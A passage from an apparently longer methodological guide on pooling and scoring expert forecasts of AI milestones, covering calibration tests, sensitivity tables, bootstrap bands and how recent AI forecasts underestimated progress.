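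Giving E and F a borrowed spread before scoring them removes the penalty, but their scores then partly reflect the analyst's choice of spread. It is fairer to compare everyone's medians by absolute error and to score ranges only among the people who gave them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that absolute error is a proper score when the point forecast is the median of the person's distribution. If E was naming her most likely year instead, the comparison is still unfair to her.

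Everyone in the comparison should also have answered the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of questions depend on how predictable the questions were as well as on skill, so a respondent who skips the hard ones can look like the best forecaster on the panel.

### A calibration check

A calibration check asks whether outcomes fall where the pool's probabilities imply they should. It takes three steps:

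1. For each resolved question, read off the pool's cumulative probability at the outcome. If the milestone arrives in year 15, the example panel's value is 53%.
2. Collect these values over many questions. About a tenth of them should fall between 0 and 10%, a tenth between 10% and 20%, and so on.
3. Look at the average and then at the variance. With the values written as fractions, the average should be near 0.5 and the variance near 1/12. If the average is about right, a larger variance means that the ranges are too narrow, and a smaller one that they are too wide.

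The order matters in the last step. If every outcome lands near the pool's 90th percentile, the variance of the outcomes' percentiles is close to zero, and an analyst who looked only at the variance would conclude that the ranges were too wide.

A pool that contains point masses needs a rule for outcomes that fall on one. If E is taken literally, the curve jumps from 15% to 32% at year 6, so a milestone that arrives then has no single value. Gneiting and Ranjan choose a value at random within the jump.

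When experts give only a few quantiles, the analyst can count how many outcomes fall between them. In the studies that Nane and Cooke use, experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, so the expected shares *p* of outcomes in the four intervals are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *s* is the observed share in each interval and *n* is the number of questions, the test statistic is

2*n* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The analyst compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose ten outcomes fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 into the intervals. The statistic is 6.2, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so this expert passes the usual 5% test. Yet four outcomes fell outside her 90% ranges, and a well-calibrated expert would have four or more such misses only about once in 80 sets of ten questions. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that with so few questions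 the approximation is poor and the test can detect only large differences. Counting the misses is a useful second check.

A badly calibrated forecaster can be more accurate than a well-calibrated one. Nane and Cooke describe two forecasters who use the same ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, giving each one on 100 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as she said. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days when he gave less than even odds and on 99% of the days when he gave more. He is badly calibrated, but his Brier score is better (0.09 against her 0.17). Nane and Cooke consider this a flaw in the Brier score. But someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be better off with the second forecaster, and could correct his probabilities once he had a track record.

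### Checks to run before the outcome

For a milestone decades away, the analyst can't wait to score the forecast, but she can rerun the pool under other reasonable choices and see how far the result moves. The top row of this table is the main forecast for the example panel, and each row below it changes one choice.

| What changes | Chance by year 3 | Chance by year 10 | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
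| Nothing (linear pool, single numbers as medians, borrowed spread) | 7.3% | 40% | 13.7 years |
| Leave E and F out | 5.9% | 40% | 13.8 years |
| Take E and F literally | 4.0% | 43% | 13.8 years |
| Read E and F as most likely years | 4.8% | 34% | 16.9 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.9% | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Quantile averaging (log years) | 2.6% | 33% | 14.3 years |
| Median pool | 3.1% | 29% | 15.9 years |
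| Fixed-year question, if it doubles every waiting time | 1.1% | 19% | 27.4 years |

(The figure of 34% was 33% earlier, when E and F had B's spread.)

Nobody has asked these six people the fixed-year question, so the last row is a stress test. It applies the factor of two by which the two question formats differed in Grace and colleagues' pooled HLMI answers. Of all the rows, it changes the chance by year 10 the most. An analyst who explains the pooling rule but not the question wording has probably left out the more important choice.

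Changing one choice at a time makes the table easy to read but understates the range. Leaving out E and F and using the logarithmic pool gives 47% by year 10. Averaging quantiles, reading the single numbers as most likely years, and doubling every waiting time gives 6%. The analyst should publish the table and mention these extremes below it. The range from 6% to 47% isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has said how likely each combination of choices is to be right.

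### What to publish

The report should state how many people answered, how many gave only a point value, and what the analyst did with those values. It should also name the pooling rule and the weights, quote the exact question, and give the survey date.

The forecast should include at least two points on the curve. Adamczewski urges analysts to give the dates by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%, rather than only the year it reaches 50%. He adds that rounding these dates to the nearest decade loses nothing of value. Giving two dates shows that the result is a distribution. He also grades each of his own choices by how much it matters and how confident he is that it is an improvement, a practice worth copying.

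Readers also need to see how far apart the individual curves are. In a large survey, the middle half of the respondents' probabilities at two dates is enough, and in a small panel the analyst can simply print everyone's. A short report on the example panel could read:

> Six people answered, two of them with only a single number of years. The analyst treated each of those numbers as a median and gave it the typical spread of the other four forecasts. An equally weighted average of the six curves gives a 10% chance within 3.5 years, 50% within 14 years and 90% within 63 years. The individual chances within 10 years were 9%, 10%, 17%, 42%, 73% and 90%. Changing one method at a time gives a pooled chance within 10 years of between 19% and 44%.

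### The band around the line

Many survey charts show a bold curve with a shaded band around it, and the band can mean two very different things.

A *bootstrap interval* shows how precisely the survey has measured the average. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and recalculates the average curve. After about a thousand repetitions, the interval covers the middle 95% of those averages at each date. The range of opinion comes from the individual curves, for example the 25th to the 75th percentile of the respondents' probabilities at each date.

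For the example panel, the average chance by year 10 is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 65%. If 600 people held the same mixture of views, the interval for the average would shrink to 38% to 43%, but the individual answers would still range from 9% to 90%.

The narrow band on the AI Impacts charts is a bootstrap interval, but readers expect a band there to show the uncertainty of the forecast. As Adamczewski notes, the charts showed the range of opinion only through a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves, which give a rough idea of how much people disagree.

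The interval also doesn't cover errors that the respondents share. Surveying thousands of people can give a very precise estimate of their average forecast, but that average can still be wrong by decades.

### How pooled AI forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, at least on questions about what AI systems can do. The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and that superforecasters underestimated it most. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports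 that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all subjects.

The institute's newer expert panel has made similar errors. Late in 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the benchmark is small. A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that 33% was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them, so the improvement was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

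The widest recent review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached by spring 2026 |
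| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparent solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

METR's May result on time horizons had passed the public's median forecast but not the slightly higher medians of the experts and superforecasters. Those medians could still prove close, though Todd thinks his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year is on track.

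Todd found that AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it described. It still underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three were within his intervals and two were also much too slow.

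This review is biased towards finding that forecasts were too slow. Three of the table's four questions haven't reached their deadlines, and before then a forecast can be proved too slow but not too fast. For example, Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 can't be judged too high until the year is over. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. The tournament's questions had reached their deadlines, and those forecasts were also mostly too slow, so the bias probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

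Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none.

### When the misses all fall on one side

If forecasters' errors were independent, some forecasts would be too fast and others too slow, and averaging would cancel much of the error. A run of misses in one direction suggests that the forecasters share a mistake. A likely one, which Todd identifies, is placing forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster trend since 2024. He often did this because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress would last. Anyone who reasoned the same way would have been too slow on every benchmark. The misses on coding, mathematics and time horizons are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

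Nane and Cooke show how strong shared error can be outside AI. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts gave ranges for 16 quantities with known values. Nane and Cooke recorded the percentile of each expert's distribution at which each true value fell. Differences between the quantities accounted for 55% of the variance in these percentiles, and differences between the experts for less than 2%. For two of the quantities, the true value was above all 20 experts' medians. If errors were independent and each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, all 20 medians would fall on the same side of the truth for about one in half a million quantities.

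Adding spread doesn't correct this kind of error. A wider range may contain the outcome, but the outcome still falls on the same side of the median every time. Suppose the example panel's waiting times are all too long by a factor of 1.5. Dividing them by 1.5 raises the chance that the event happens by year 10 from 40% to 53%. Widening everyone's range by a factor of 1.5 on the log scale raises it only to 42%, and adds probability to very late dates as well as very early ones.

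An analyst who suspects a shared error has to move the centre of the pool, but it is hard to know how far. The analyst can't infer the right factor for a milestone in the 2040s from misses on benchmark scores a year ahead, and the forecasts about GDP and employment needed no such correction. The shifted result therefore belongs in the sensitivity table, on a row that states the assumed factor, and the headline forecast should stay as the respondents gave it.
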